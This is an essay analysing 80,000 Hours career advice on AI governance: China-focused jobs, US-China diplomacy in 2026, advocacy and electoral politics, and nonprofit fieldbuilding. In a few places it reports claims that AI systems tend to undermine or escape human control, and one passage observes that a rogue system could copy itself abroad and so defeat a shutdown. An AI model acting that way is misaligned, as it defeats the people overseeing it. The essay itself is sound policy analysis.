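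The staff cite growing Chinese interest in AI safety as evidence that coordination is possible. In April they relied on a 2020 CSET survey of 49 Chinese AI researchers, in which 71% described concern about AI safety in China as moderate, 6% described it as significant, and 96% agreed that the next generation of AI would need international conventions. By September the staff had replaced the survey with newer evidence. Since 2023 Chinese rules have required security assessments for generative AI, and a 2025 governance framework acknowledges that humans might lose control of AI. Leading Chinese scientists also took part in a 2025 dialogue in Shanghai whose participants agreed that some systems already show a tendency to undermine their creators' control. This is better evidence than the survey because the rules place a burden on companies, while researchers could favor a convention without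 giving anything up. The staff conclude only that the problem is "somewhat tractable".

The staff also argue that hardly anyone does this work. They guess that fewer than 1,000 people work full-time on AI governance worldwide, and that fewer than 10% of those, or fewer than 100 people, are trying to improve coordination between China and the West. The 10% comes from an October 2021 count at two organizations, GovAI and the Partnership on AI, where three of 60 employees worked on topics related to China. That is 5%, or 50 people in a field of 1,000. Even a random sample of 60 would leave a plausible range of 1% to 14%, or 10 to 140 people. This sample wasn't random, and because both organizations are Western, it is very weak evidence of how many people do similar work in Beijing or Shanghai. The staff admit the figures are rough, but they kept the 2021 estimate when they rewrote other parts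 of the review in 2026.

The last argument in favor is that knowledge of China remains useful if the AI plans fail, because governments and businesses want it too.

Against all this, 80,000 Hours sets four conditions for a large impact, much like those in its 2019 article on government careers:

1. The person is in a position to influence key decisions when they come.
2. The person has the judgment and expertise to influence them for the better.
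3. AI turns out to have major downsides or benefits.
4. Coordination is achievable, but would not happen anyway.

Here too, the staff expect the median person to have little impact, a conclusion that is hard to avoid when success requires meeting four conditions. If the conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of at least 84% for the median person to succeed. The staff still recommend the path because the impact could be very large if all four are met.

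Each person meets or fails the first two conditions separately, but the last two are the same for everyone, which affects how many people should enter. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 40% chance that the last two both hold, and that each specialist has a 5% chance of meeting the first two. If one well-placed specialist is enough, 20 specialists give a 26% chance of success and 100 give almost 40%. Another 100 add only about a quarter of a percentage point. On these assumptions, more people should enter than Todd and Tse asked for in 2018, but a few hundred would be too many.

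80,000 Hours also warns that people on this path can do harm. Someone who acts alone, believing it is justified, could damage relations that others have spent years building, so the staff advise consulting a network first. Another risk is that a useful compromise might make some harmful use of AI easier.

### The jobs and who can hold them

Citizenship is rarely a formal requirement outside jobs that need a security clearance, but it matters a lot in practice. In the April version, the staff sorted jobs by the nationality they suited best. They have since dropped that arrangement and now describe Chinese citizenship or heritage as an advantage for some jobs and irrelevant for others.

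| Job | Who is likely to get it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research at a Chinese AI company | People with a strong research record and good Chinese | The work may speed up the company; some employers are under US trade restrictions |
| Safety research at a Chinese university | The same people; juniors need a lab that already does safety work | Some institutes are under US trade restrictions |
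| Governance research at a Chinese think tank or university | Mostly Chinese citizens from top Chinese universities, preferably with a technical degree | Most institutes have ties to the state |
| Risk or policy adviser at a Chinese AI company | People with legal or policy expertise who understand the technology | The job may mostly serve the company's success |
| China analyst at a US or UK think tank | People with Mandarin and a background in international relations or China studies | Close ties with China can block a US clearance; China may impose sanctions |
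| Research on long-term risks or on cooperation | People of any nationality who can run projects with little direction | Few full-time posts on China |
| Translation | People of any nationality with excellent Chinese and English | Mostly contract work |

Think tanks in China have more direct access to officials than most Western ones. Former vice foreign minister Fu Ying heads one at Tsinghua University, and most of its members are retired government officials. Chinese think tanks usually prefer degrees in computer science or engineering to degrees in the humanities, so the graduates Todd and Tse had in mind in 2018 would be weak candidates even if they had the required citizenship.

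Western analysts have less direct influence on Beijing, but some join unofficial dialogues in which experts from both sides can say things their governments can't. Chinese readers quickly get translations of Western writing on AI, while much less Chinese writing is translated for Western readers, a gap that translators help to close. AI has probably made routine translation a poor career, though someone still has to know which Chinese documents matter and how officials will read them.

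Helen Toner of CSET has suggested that long stays in China, or close contact with Chinese nationals, could make it harder to get an American security clearance later in a career. Yet the 2018 guide recommends spending at least a year in China, because research alone doesn't teach someone how people there think. Matthew Pottinger reported from Beijing for Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal* and still became US deputy national security adviser. 80,000 Hours expects foreign correspondents to have less trouble getting a clearance than people who have worked for organizations with ties to the Chinese government.

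Chinese citizens face similar limits at home and abroad. Studying abroad for more than six months may disqualify them from certain public jobs in China, such as police posts. In the United States, a law firm noticed a sharp increase in investigations of researchers with ties to China in early 2025. Britain vets Chinese students who apply for postgraduate work in AI. Since October 2025, a new visa has made it easier for foreign scientists and engineers to enter China. But in 2021, China put the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on the country, under sanctions that ban travel to China.

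Someone who wants to advise the US government should ask about security clearances before moving to Beijing or taking a job at a company under US trade restrictions, such as Huawei, SenseTime or Z.ai.

### Cooperation or rivalry

Supporters of this path believe that the two countries could agree on more if they understood each other better. Sihao Huang described the danger of not talking on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024. If China could take a step that made AI progress extremely fast, others would want it to talk to the rest of the world first. If America were about to take that step, a Chinese leader who expected permanent American dominance might consider a nuclear attack to prevent it. Talking is valuable even between enemies in this situation, because either side could start a war based on a guess about the other.

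People who work on AI safety inside China have been fairly hopeful. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), an interview with Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, describes Chinese work on AI safety as much more advanced than outsiders generally realize, and international coordination as "quite possible". Tse and Ng have built careers on that possibility, but they also see Chinese laboratories and officials more closely than most of their critics do. In AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), the American investor Kevin Xu says he sees more similarities than differences between the two countries on AI safety.

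Others regard Chinese interest in AI governance as part of the competition. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) treats Beijing's diplomacy at the United Nations and elsewhere as a threat to the American lead. On that view, a Westerner who helps Chinese proposals gain acceptance may be working for a competitor.

In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) summarizes a related argument he often hears from people in the AI industry, that America should slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. He adds that many of them begin by admitting they are not China experts. This is a problem for them because their argument depends on a claim about what China will do. Even someone who wants America to stay ahead no matter what needs good information on what Beijing intends, so the argument from rivalry supports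 some of the analyst jobs. It is much more damaging to the case for working inside a Chinese company.

Several analysts reject the choice between friendship with China and a race. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, wants the countries to "compete like hell" while keeping enough guardrails to prevent conflict, according to 80,000 Hours. He considers the competition a long-term condition that no grand bargain can end. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that Chinese policymakers have to see AI safety as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. He thinks they began taking climate change seriously in the late 2000s for reasons that went well beyond energy security. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, objects to American plans that treat China as the last and most difficult country to bring in, because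 China already has extensive AI rules.

If Chan is right, foreigners can do less than the career review implies. The most useful people would be Chinese experts whom officials already trust, and foreigners would help mainly by supplying evidence those experts can use.

### What happened in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the most advanced AI development worldwide, which he said would require cooperation with China. The Chinese foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering". Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, told The News International that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms (*Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). The skeptics would have predicted this, though President Trump also rejected such limits.

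Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from an American think tank, reported that the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on superintelligence and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither agreed to slow anything down. After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they would create "joint guardrails" for AI, and his treasury secretary said they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. The Chinese record of the meeting is short and adds little, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

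The governments rejected the ambitious proposal and accepted some modest ones within about two months, which fits Sullivan's view better than either of the simpler views. The outcome also creates work for specialists, because an incident channel is of little use until both sides agree, in both languages, on what counts as an incident.

### What worries Beijing

Julian Gewirtz, who handled China and Taiwan at the National Security Council under President Biden, told 80,000 Hours that the Communist Party's main concern is the security of its own rule. In Chinese texts, warnings of an extreme loss of control refer to political control as well as control of an AI system. He thinks Beijing is most likely to change its policy if it senses danger at home, and next most likely if it sees Washington regulate American companies. He also thinks Anthropic's Mythos influenced Chinese thinking about AI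 risk more than anything else in the past year or so, because Beijing already feared American cyberattacks.

*AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes an essay by China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, that put threats to social stability first, including deepfakes and influence operations, and cyber threats second. Chen did not mention human extinction. Some of China's skepticism about AI safety calls comes from confidence in the state. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the attitude that if an AI system went rogue, Beijing could simply shut it down, black out the internet and arrest those responsible. That would work against a system confined to Chinese machines, but not against one that had copied itself abroad.

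On November 16, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published a much stronger warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical difficulties of governing AI globally, 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop goals humans did not intend and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. Some readers may, however, take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

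The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, although 青原 introduces it as more alarming than the deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons listed before it. Much of the rest concerns inequality between rich and poor countries. The essay insists that AI must always stay under human control but doesn't ask anyone to slow down. It blames unnamed countries for eroding trust through export controls and exclusive clubs, and says this has delayed cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. It proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

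People who want to talk about loss of control with Chinese colleagues can now cite a Party journal instead of an American company, which is encouraging. The proposed order of work is less encouraging, because disaster relief projects could take years to build trust and the dangers the essay describes might arrive before then.

The essay also shows why it helps to know Chinese. It says that AI might develop such goals during a 智能爆发. Sheehan and others discuss this as an "intelligence explosion", the English term for AI improving itself faster and faster. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take it more loosely as a burst of intelligence. If the writer did too, they may have meant only rapid progress. An analyst who reads only an English translation wouldn't know the term was ambiguous.

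If the Chinese government became more concerned about advanced AI, it would not necessarily become more cautious. Gewirtz expects the clearest sign that it takes the technology seriously to be a material step, such as putting computing power under central control or buying more of the Nvidia chips it has so far rationed. A government preparing for a race would take the same steps. Someone who persuades Chinese officials that AI will soon be extremely powerful might therefore increase investment in AI before improving its safety.

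### How far behind China is

The case for protecting the American lead depends partly on its size. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data center has 7% of the capacity of the world's biggest. This suggests a very wide gap in computing power, though it compares single sites rather than countries. Chinese models are only about six months behind American ones, and 80,000 Hours attributes this small gap largely to American chips and copied American models.

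These figures weaken the claim that America must avoid any delay. If Chinese progress depends so heavily on American technology, the United States could lengthen its lead by protecting that technology better, and spend the extra time on testing. 80,000 Hours makes this argument in its videos. But the *Qiushi* essay names export controls as one reason trust is eroding and cooperation is slow, so the measures 80,000 Hours supports could make the careers it recommends in its review harder. The measures and the careers may both still be worthwhile. The staff don't discuss this conflict in the review. A specialist who could estimate how much a given restriction would reduce cooperation would be useful to both sides of the argument.

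Chinese models trail American ones by six months, so any dangerous ability in an American model may soon appear in a Chinese one. This is the best reason to want good safety researchers in Chinese companies. The objection is that they would help those companies catch up, and 80,000 Hours now takes it more seriously. Between April and September 2026, it added a warning to its description of these jobs that an employee might simply speed up the technology and make the race worse. It now recommends such work only under leaders who already care about the risks.

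Recent remarks by Chinese executives suggest that this condition may be hard to meet. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reported. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu of Huawei wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the dangers American companies were debating, and said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace". A safety researcher who joined a company with that attitude could easily end up making its products more reliable without changing its plans. University research seems safer for most people who could do either, because there they can publish methods that every company can use.

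The events of 2026 have probably raised the value of government jobs the most, because US and Chinese officials will decide what the new dialogue covers and who responds when someone reports an incident. 80,000 Hours says it has not investigated China-focused jobs in the US government or technology policy jobs in the Chinese government. An American would usually need a security clearance for the US jobs, and the years in China that would make them good at the work could prevent them from getting one.

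## Communications, advocacy and electoral politics

People can also influence AI policy from outside government, in jobs that rarely need a security clearance. Early advisers were wary of this work because it usually means seeking publicity. By June 2026, 80,000 Hours listed four such paths (journalism, public thought leadership, advocacy and US electoral politics) and had marked electoral politics as a "key bottleneck".

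### Why early advisers avoided publicity

In 2017 Brundage and Flynn both wanted research to come before campaigning, because there were few good proposals to advocate and a bad law would be hard to undo. Advisers also feared that publicity would distort the message, as it had when people came to think 80,000 Hours was mainly about earning to give. The case for worrying about advanced AI has more steps than the case for donating a salary, so it is easier to garble. A scientist who first hears it as a story about killer robots has some reason to ignore the subject afterwards.

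The damage can spread to people outside the campaign. An official who sits through one badly prepared meeting may refuse to meet the next group. Polarization is probably harder to repair than a bad meeting, because once one party adopts an issue, the other may oppose it for that reason alone. *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)*, a guide for effective altruists, lists cautiousness as especially important for lobbyists, ballot-initiative organizers and candidates, and prudence for policy journalists. It gives no such warning for congressional staff or think tank jobs.

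These worries made most sense when few people were discussing the subject, because a clumsy campaign may be worse than none if silence would keep the issue out of politics. Once politicians and newspapers are discussing it anyway, staying quiet leaves other people to explain it.

### What changed in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within months millions of people had used it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies did so. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua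 Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The May statement was short enough to be hard to distort, and people could sign it easily because it asked nobody to do anything. It probably improved campaigners' credibility more than it influenced policy. Campaigners accused of repeating science fiction could now point out that the companies' own chief executives had signed it.

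Advisers and researchers became more public too. MIRI made communication and policy its priorities that year. The journalist Ezra Klein discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast whether slowing AI research was desirable, and said experts would have to move to Washington and spend years building relationships there.

80,000 Hours later started a video series, AI in Context. One 40-minute episode retells a story from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the bestselling book by MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares. 80,000 Hours dropped several plot points, made the fictional AI more like current models, and then published a list of the changes. Publishing the list is a good way to handle distortion, though most viewers will never see it.

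### How the jobs are meant to work

These jobs work differently, though people often group them together as "communications". The table is partly based on two reviews that 80,000 Hours published on March 18, 2026, *AI safety advocacy* and *US electoral politics*.

| Job | How it might help | What entry requires | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalism | Informs people by finding facts that companies or governments would rather hide | Reporting skill and good sources | Readers stop trusting a reporter who seems to be campaigning |
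| Public writing and video | Persuades people that a risk is real or urgent | An audience, or the ability to win one | Simplified claims turn out wrong and discredit better ones |
| Advocacy | Gets particular officials or companies to take a particular step | Usually experience in politics, law, communications or lobbying | A poor meeting costs other groups their access |
| Campaign work | Changes who makes the decisions | No set credentials; tolerance for low pay and insecurity | The winner ignores the issue; the employee can't easily work for the other party later |
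| Running for office | Makes the person one of the decision-makers | Often citizenship; months or years of work, often unpaid | Most campaigns lose, at a high cost to the candidate's family and career |

Journalism can be useful without arguing for a law. A frustrated Meta employee gave Reuters documents in which the company estimated that about 10% of its revenue, around $16 billion a year, came from ads for scams and for goods it had banned. 80,000 Hours treats this as important evidence on whether technology companies will do the right thing when it costs them a lot. Journalists also investigate the AI safety movement, as Politico did in 2023 when it reported on the AI fellows in Congress. Someone who becomes a reporter to support the movement therefore has to be willing to publish stories that damage it.

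A small audience can be enough for a writer if it includes the right people. 80,000 Hours notes that legislative staff and employees of the leading AI companies spend a lot of time on Twitter and Substack. A public profile is also one of the few credentials someone can start building without an employer.

Advocates start from a decision they want someone to make and work out whom that person listens to. One might spend the week negotiating an amendment while another organizes volunteers to call their representatives. The advisers say the job suits people who like meeting strangers and can accept partial victories. An expert told them, "I’d rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages." Some advocates also said that applicants overestimate how much deep knowledge of AI the work requires.

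### How California passed its law

The advocates' main example is California's SB-53, signed in September 2025. It requires the developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety protocols, report catastrophic incidents and protect whistleblowers. 80,000 Hours describes how it passed:

1. In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced a stricter bill, SB-1047, which would have required safety tests before release and made developers liable for some kinds of harm. Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and other groups helped to get it through the legislature.
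2. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it seven months later and asked a panel to suggest another approach. The panel recommended transparency and protection for whistleblowers.
3. Wiener put down a placeholder for a new bill in January 2025, using the panel's ideas and much of the old coalition.
4. Companies fought over definitions until the final hours. Wiener limited the bill to the largest developers and dropped a requirement for outside audits.
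5. The governor's office joined in August, settled the final terms and signed the bill.

Advocates clearly contributed to this, but it is hard to tell how much. Suppose the bill could pass only with the support of the senator, the panel and three advocacy groups. All five could truthfully claim to have made the difference, and a donor who added up their claims would count five laws instead of one. If the bill would have passed without one of the groups, that group might still believe it had been essential, because nobody can rerun the legislative session without it. Supporters can also get a law passed by removing the provisions that would have had the most effect. California's law passed because its supporters gave up the audits, which someone worried about misleading safety claims might have wanted most.

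80,000 Hours accepts that advocates rarely know whether they caused an outcome, and warns that they may never achieve their goals. Not knowing what effect they had makes it hard for advocates to learn from experience. An advocate might repeat a useless tactic for years because a bill happened to pass the first time they used it.

### Why electoral politics is marked a bottleneck

80,000 Hours rates electoral politics "recommended" but advocacy only "sometimes recommended". It has not explained why electoral politics had the bottleneck label in June 2026 and advocacy did not. The difference is odd because, in a survey cited in 80,000 Hours' own review, AI safety leaders rated advocacy the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance.

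The most likely explanation is that many more readers can enter electoral work. Campaigns take on volunteers within weeks, require no particular background and promote people quickly. They are short of staff partly because few people will accept the low pay and job insecurity. Advocacy groups also struggle to find good applicants, but there are few such groups and they mostly want people with experience. 80,000 Hours advises readers without experience to first spend about a year in a job such as legislative staffing or public relations.

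This is a reasonable way to use the label, but there is little evidence for the shortage. The electoral review says that "many people believe" campaigns face an unusual lack of talent, but gives no numbers. 80,000 Hours also investigated the higher-rated electoral path less thoroughly, describing that review as medium-depth and the advocacy review as in-depth.

The rest of the case for elections depends on close races. In 2017 a tie in one district meant that a random draw decided control of Virginia's lower house. Campaign work matters much less in lopsided races, as an invented example shows. Suppose forecasts show two candidates level, and the final margin typically differs from the forecast by four percentage points (one standard deviation). A better campaign that adds half a point to a candidate's margin raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. If the candidate trails by ten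 points, the same half point raises the chance from 0.6% to 0.9%. If ten staff members share the credit equally in the close race, each adds about half a percentage point to the chance of winning. The winner is then one of 435 members of the House, and might never work on AI.

Some readers object that elections are zero-sum, because when one side hires better staff, the other does too. 80,000 Hours replies that campaigns are too inefficient to respond this way, and that many offices attract no serious competition. In 2024, six candidates for California's state assembly had no opponent in their primary. In a seat that one party always wins, the primary decides which kind of Democrat or Republican holds it. Wiener holds such a seat, and another Democrat in his place might not have written an AI bill.

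80,000 Hours also tells readers who want to run for office that they have a good chance of being better officials than whoever they would replace, though it adds that people with other priorities may disagree. Carrick Flynn, who had warned in 2017 against acting too soon, ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022. Donors connected to effective altruism made his campaign one of the best-funded primary campaigns in American history, according to *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power*, but he received about half as many votes as the winner. The essay argues that effective altruists would achieve more by influencing politicians who already hold office.

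One defeat doesn't prove this, but it fits the other evidence fairly well. Sitting state legislators introduced the two best-known American laws on advanced AI, SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act. That is a better reason to run for a state legislature, which 80,000 Hours suggests as a realistic place to start, than to begin with a campaign for Congress.

The review also recommends politics to people who expect powerful AI soon, because elections come on a fixed schedule and newcomers can be useful within months. This argument was stronger in March 2026, when the midterm elections were eight months away, than it is now. Apart from special elections, the next races for Congress are in November 2028, and the winners take office in January 2029. Under the simple model used earlier for research projects, the chance that powerful AI arrives before then is about 38% if the median forecast is three years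 away, and about 15% if it is nine. A few states elect legislators in 2027, which is another reason to start there.

### Whether messages change minds

Campaign staff can help a campaign without changing many opinions, for example by getting supporters to vote. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on whether contact such as door-knocking and mail changes which candidate people choose. The best estimate of the average effect in general elections was zero. Early contact sometimes persuaded people, but the effect faded before election day. Contact had a larger effect in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't just follow their party.

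The experiments were about candidates, so they are only a rough guide to whether a video can persuade people that AI is dangerous. Opinions on a new subject are probably easier to change than party loyalty. But the effects faded, which suggests that reaching a large audience may not change opinions for long.

Comparing videos by cost is even harder. Suppose, with invented figures, that a video costs $200,000 and five million people each watch ten minutes of it. That is 250 minutes of attention per dollar. A podcast episode that costs $10,000 and holds 20,000 listeners for an hour gets only 120. If the podcast's listeners are five times as likely to work in government or at an AI company, and a funder weights their minutes accordingly, the podcast's figure rises to 600, more than twice the video's. The ranking depends on a weight that the funder has to guess, and none of these numbers measures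 whether anyone changed their mind.

Researchers could measure that by showing the video to a random half of a sample, showing the other half something unrelated, and questioning everyone again a month later. To detect a rise from 64% to 67% in the share who think AI is moving too fast, they would need about 4,000 people in each half. An organization that makes expensive videos could afford this experiment, and donors would learn much more from it than from a view count.

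AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October, found that 64% of US adults hold this view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% said AI was developing too slowly.

The poll suggests that persuading people of the danger is no longer the main problem. Wiblin (2026) similarly argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities already want more care taken with AI, but don't yet consider the issue extremely important. He thinks politicians fear being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about, so they would act if voters cared more. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still vote entirely on the price of food. If so, another video explaining the risk does less than turning existing concern into a specific demand on a specific legislator. That favors advocacy over mass communication, though 80,000 Hours doesn't draw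 this conclusion.

Other polls show that the results depend heavily on the question. 80,000 Hours cites one by The Argument magazine in which 39% of voters took a positive view of AI's effect on society and 33% a negative one. Voters can like a technology and still want it to arrive more slowly, but if an advocate tells a senator that voters are hostile to AI, an industry lobbyist is likely to cite this poll in response.

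### What the 2026 elections tested

AI companies and investors treated the midterm elections as a contest over regulation. They worked mainly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

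AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races with a result when White (2026) made her first tally, in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. If each race had been a coin toss, they would have backed nine or more losers about 7% of the time. The races weren't independent, though, because the Democrats did well almost everywhere. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that the Democrats won control of Congress and that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. Wiblin guessed that AI was only the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the backlash against Republicans. Many of the industry's candidates might therefore have lost whatever their views on AI.

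Money also failed to help the other side in the most expensive fight, a Democratic primary in New York. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result may have little effect on how Congress votes on AI. The spending may have had more effect on other legislators, who could see that writing such a law might draw a well-funded campaign against them.

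Voters changed policy more directly in the ballot measures, rejecting AI data centers in 40 of 41. This is the clearest case of public anger affecting the law, but much of the anger was about living costs rather than loss of control over AI. Safety campaigners can work with people who object to their electricity bills, but those people might lose interest once a company offers to pay for the electricity.

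Congress is less likely to act soon because, as Wiblin said after the elections, strict rules still lack the votes to override a veto. He thinks the new Congress could make progress with narrower measures. He also wants hearings where company staff answer questions under oath, such as how large their biggest models are and which safety results they were too embarrassed to publish. Hearings need only a committee chair's support, so the change of party control may affect what the public learns more than what becomes law.

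### Pressure on the companies

Wiblin has also argued for careers pressuring AI companies, in an episode that describes being "a pain in the ass" to them as a real job. He wants investigators to uncover misconduct, experts to explain it to journalists and politicians, and organizers to direct public attention. According to 80,000 Hours, he thinks such efforts have an impressive record given how little work has gone into them. Many employees want to do the right thing, and the companies compete so fiercely for staff that they have to look responsible.

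When OpenAI wanted to turn from a nonprofit into a for-profit company, the attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated. Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that uses lawsuits and legal advice to promote AI safety, briefed their offices on what was at stake. The attorneys general eventually imposed several legal controls and safeguards. As with SB-53, officials held the power, and it is uncertain how much credit the advocates deserve.

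Employees have also won concessions, but these have not always lasted. In 2018, a letter signed by more than 3,000 Google staff stopped the company's work on military targeting. 80,000 Hours reports that Google has since said the US government may use its models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI's staff pressed for stronger language against domestic surveillance in a government contract, but experts say the contract still leaves considerable room for such surveillance.

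The elections may have changed the industry's political behavior more than its safety practices. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that AI super PACs were changing tactics even before the vote, in response to a backlash from both parties. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A company can reach that conclusion and lobby more quietly without changing its safety practices.

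### Partisanship

Democrats found AI a useful campaign issue in 2026, which may make it harder for advocates of regulation to win Republican votes. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns on this issue and writes as a supporter of the Democrats, so it had reason to count generously. The most common theme in the advertisements linked large technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Republican voters who hear this message mainly from Democratic campaigns could come to see regulation as a Democratic cause.

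*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". An adviser with roots in the movement may therefore be a poor messenger to Republicans, even with a good argument.

The split isn't complete yet. The October poll found majorities in both parties, and in a Washington Post survey 51% of voters trusted neither party on AI, with the rest divided almost evenly. Members of both parties have backed a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. 80,000 Hours hopes that thoughtful people will enter politics on both sides. Republicans who care about AI risk may be especially valuable because they are harder to replace. But the organization can't steer readers toward a party or candidate, because the law restricts what charities may say.

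As campaign staff make friends inside a party, they also gradually adopt its goals, which 80,000 Hours calls value drift. It suggests that people who are not very ideological and are a little wary of politics may be best suited to political work, though they may also be the least likely to apply.

### Where the videos send people

Critics closer to the movement make the opposite complaint to the Trump administration's. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists have grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should lead instead.

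80,000 Hours is an obvious target for this criticism because its videos can lead alarmed viewers to its website and job board, which has listed safety jobs at the leading AI companies. Critics say some of these jobs exist for public relations and do nothing to slow the technology, and that large salaries tempt idealistic people into helping to build it. On this view, the videos recruit people for AI companies by making them afraid of those companies.

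The staff reply that the only jobs they list at those companies are ones that could really contribute to safety, not ones that advance AI's abilities. They say they want to hear about any that are safety jobs in name only. This is a fair answer about the listings, but it doesn't settle whether safety staff make a dangerous company safer or just more respectable, and outsiders can rarely check what a particular job achieves.

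Wiblin has moved some way toward the critics. In 2026 he asked everyone at the AI companies to reconsider whether their job was still their best opportunity, since helping to advance AI now looks worse than before and purely commercial work needs them less. He still wants people inside who will object openly. But while arguing for outside pressure, he also said that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers on weak or nonexistent evidence, and that Google DeepMind has staff sign contracts barring them for life from criticizing Google. If he is right about both, a viewer who takes a company job in order to speak up may find it much harder than Wiblin hopes, and should read the contract before accepting.

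## Fieldbuilding, grantmaking and management

People who decide against working for an AI company often apply to nonprofits, where they may compete with hundreds of others for one job. In June 2026, 80,000 Hours marked six paths as "key bottlenecks", and three of them, fieldbuilding, grantmaking and scaling organizations, were jobs found mostly at nonprofits. Employers say the field can have many applicants and still be short of people, because few applicants can do these jobs without a lot of help, though some applicants think the employers are looking in the wrong places.

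### What the jobs involve

A fieldbuilder might write a course, match students with mentors or run a fellowship. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* uses university groups to show how much one organizer can matter, since a good group can greatly increase the number of students who enter the field but easily falls apart without strong organizers.

Grantmakers judge whether a plan is worth funding, ask former colleagues about the applicant, and settle the terms of the grant. They also look for work that nobody is doing and try to find someone to start it. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* includes an example from Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient Giving. He suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, run a fellowship in practical policy skills. IAPS had considered the idea before, but his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead.

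The third path covers senior managers at fast-growing organizations. A chief operating officer sets up the systems for hiring, pay and management. A chief of staff takes over part of a leader's work, such as a hiring round, so the leader can work on something more urgent.

IAPS's fellowship is another example of the shortage. One round drew thousands of applications, according to 80,000 Hours, but when IAPS advertised for someone to help run the program, only a few qualified people applied.

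### Why these three have the label

Growth in funding is the main reason AI safety needs grantmakers, managers and fieldbuilders. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. Coefficient alone gave more than $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026, 80,000 Hours reports. Much more may follow once Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Grantmakers choose where this money goes, managers help the organizations that receive it grow, and fieldbuilders bring in people for those organizations to hire.

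80,000 Hours had reasoned this way in 2022, when *Which career paths are highest-impact?* explained that operations had stopped being much of a bottleneck a few years earlier but had become one again because funders wanted to grow new organizations quickly.

More money also raises demand for specialists, but only after someone has funded a project and hired a manager for it. That is probably one reason most specialist paths have no label, alongside reasons specific to each path, such as uncertainty about how many hardware experts the field needs. 80,000 Hours has not explained each of its choices, and it published its fullest arguments for grantmaking and scaling organizations only after the labels.

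The labels are also not entirely consistent. 80,000 Hours gave none to research management or to founding new organizations, although both support other people's work. The omission is understandable for founders, because *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence of a shortage, but it names research managers as particularly hard to find. The missing label matters little in practice for research managers, since the reviews of fieldbuilding and of scaling organizations both cover their job.

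### The multiplier, and how it shrinks

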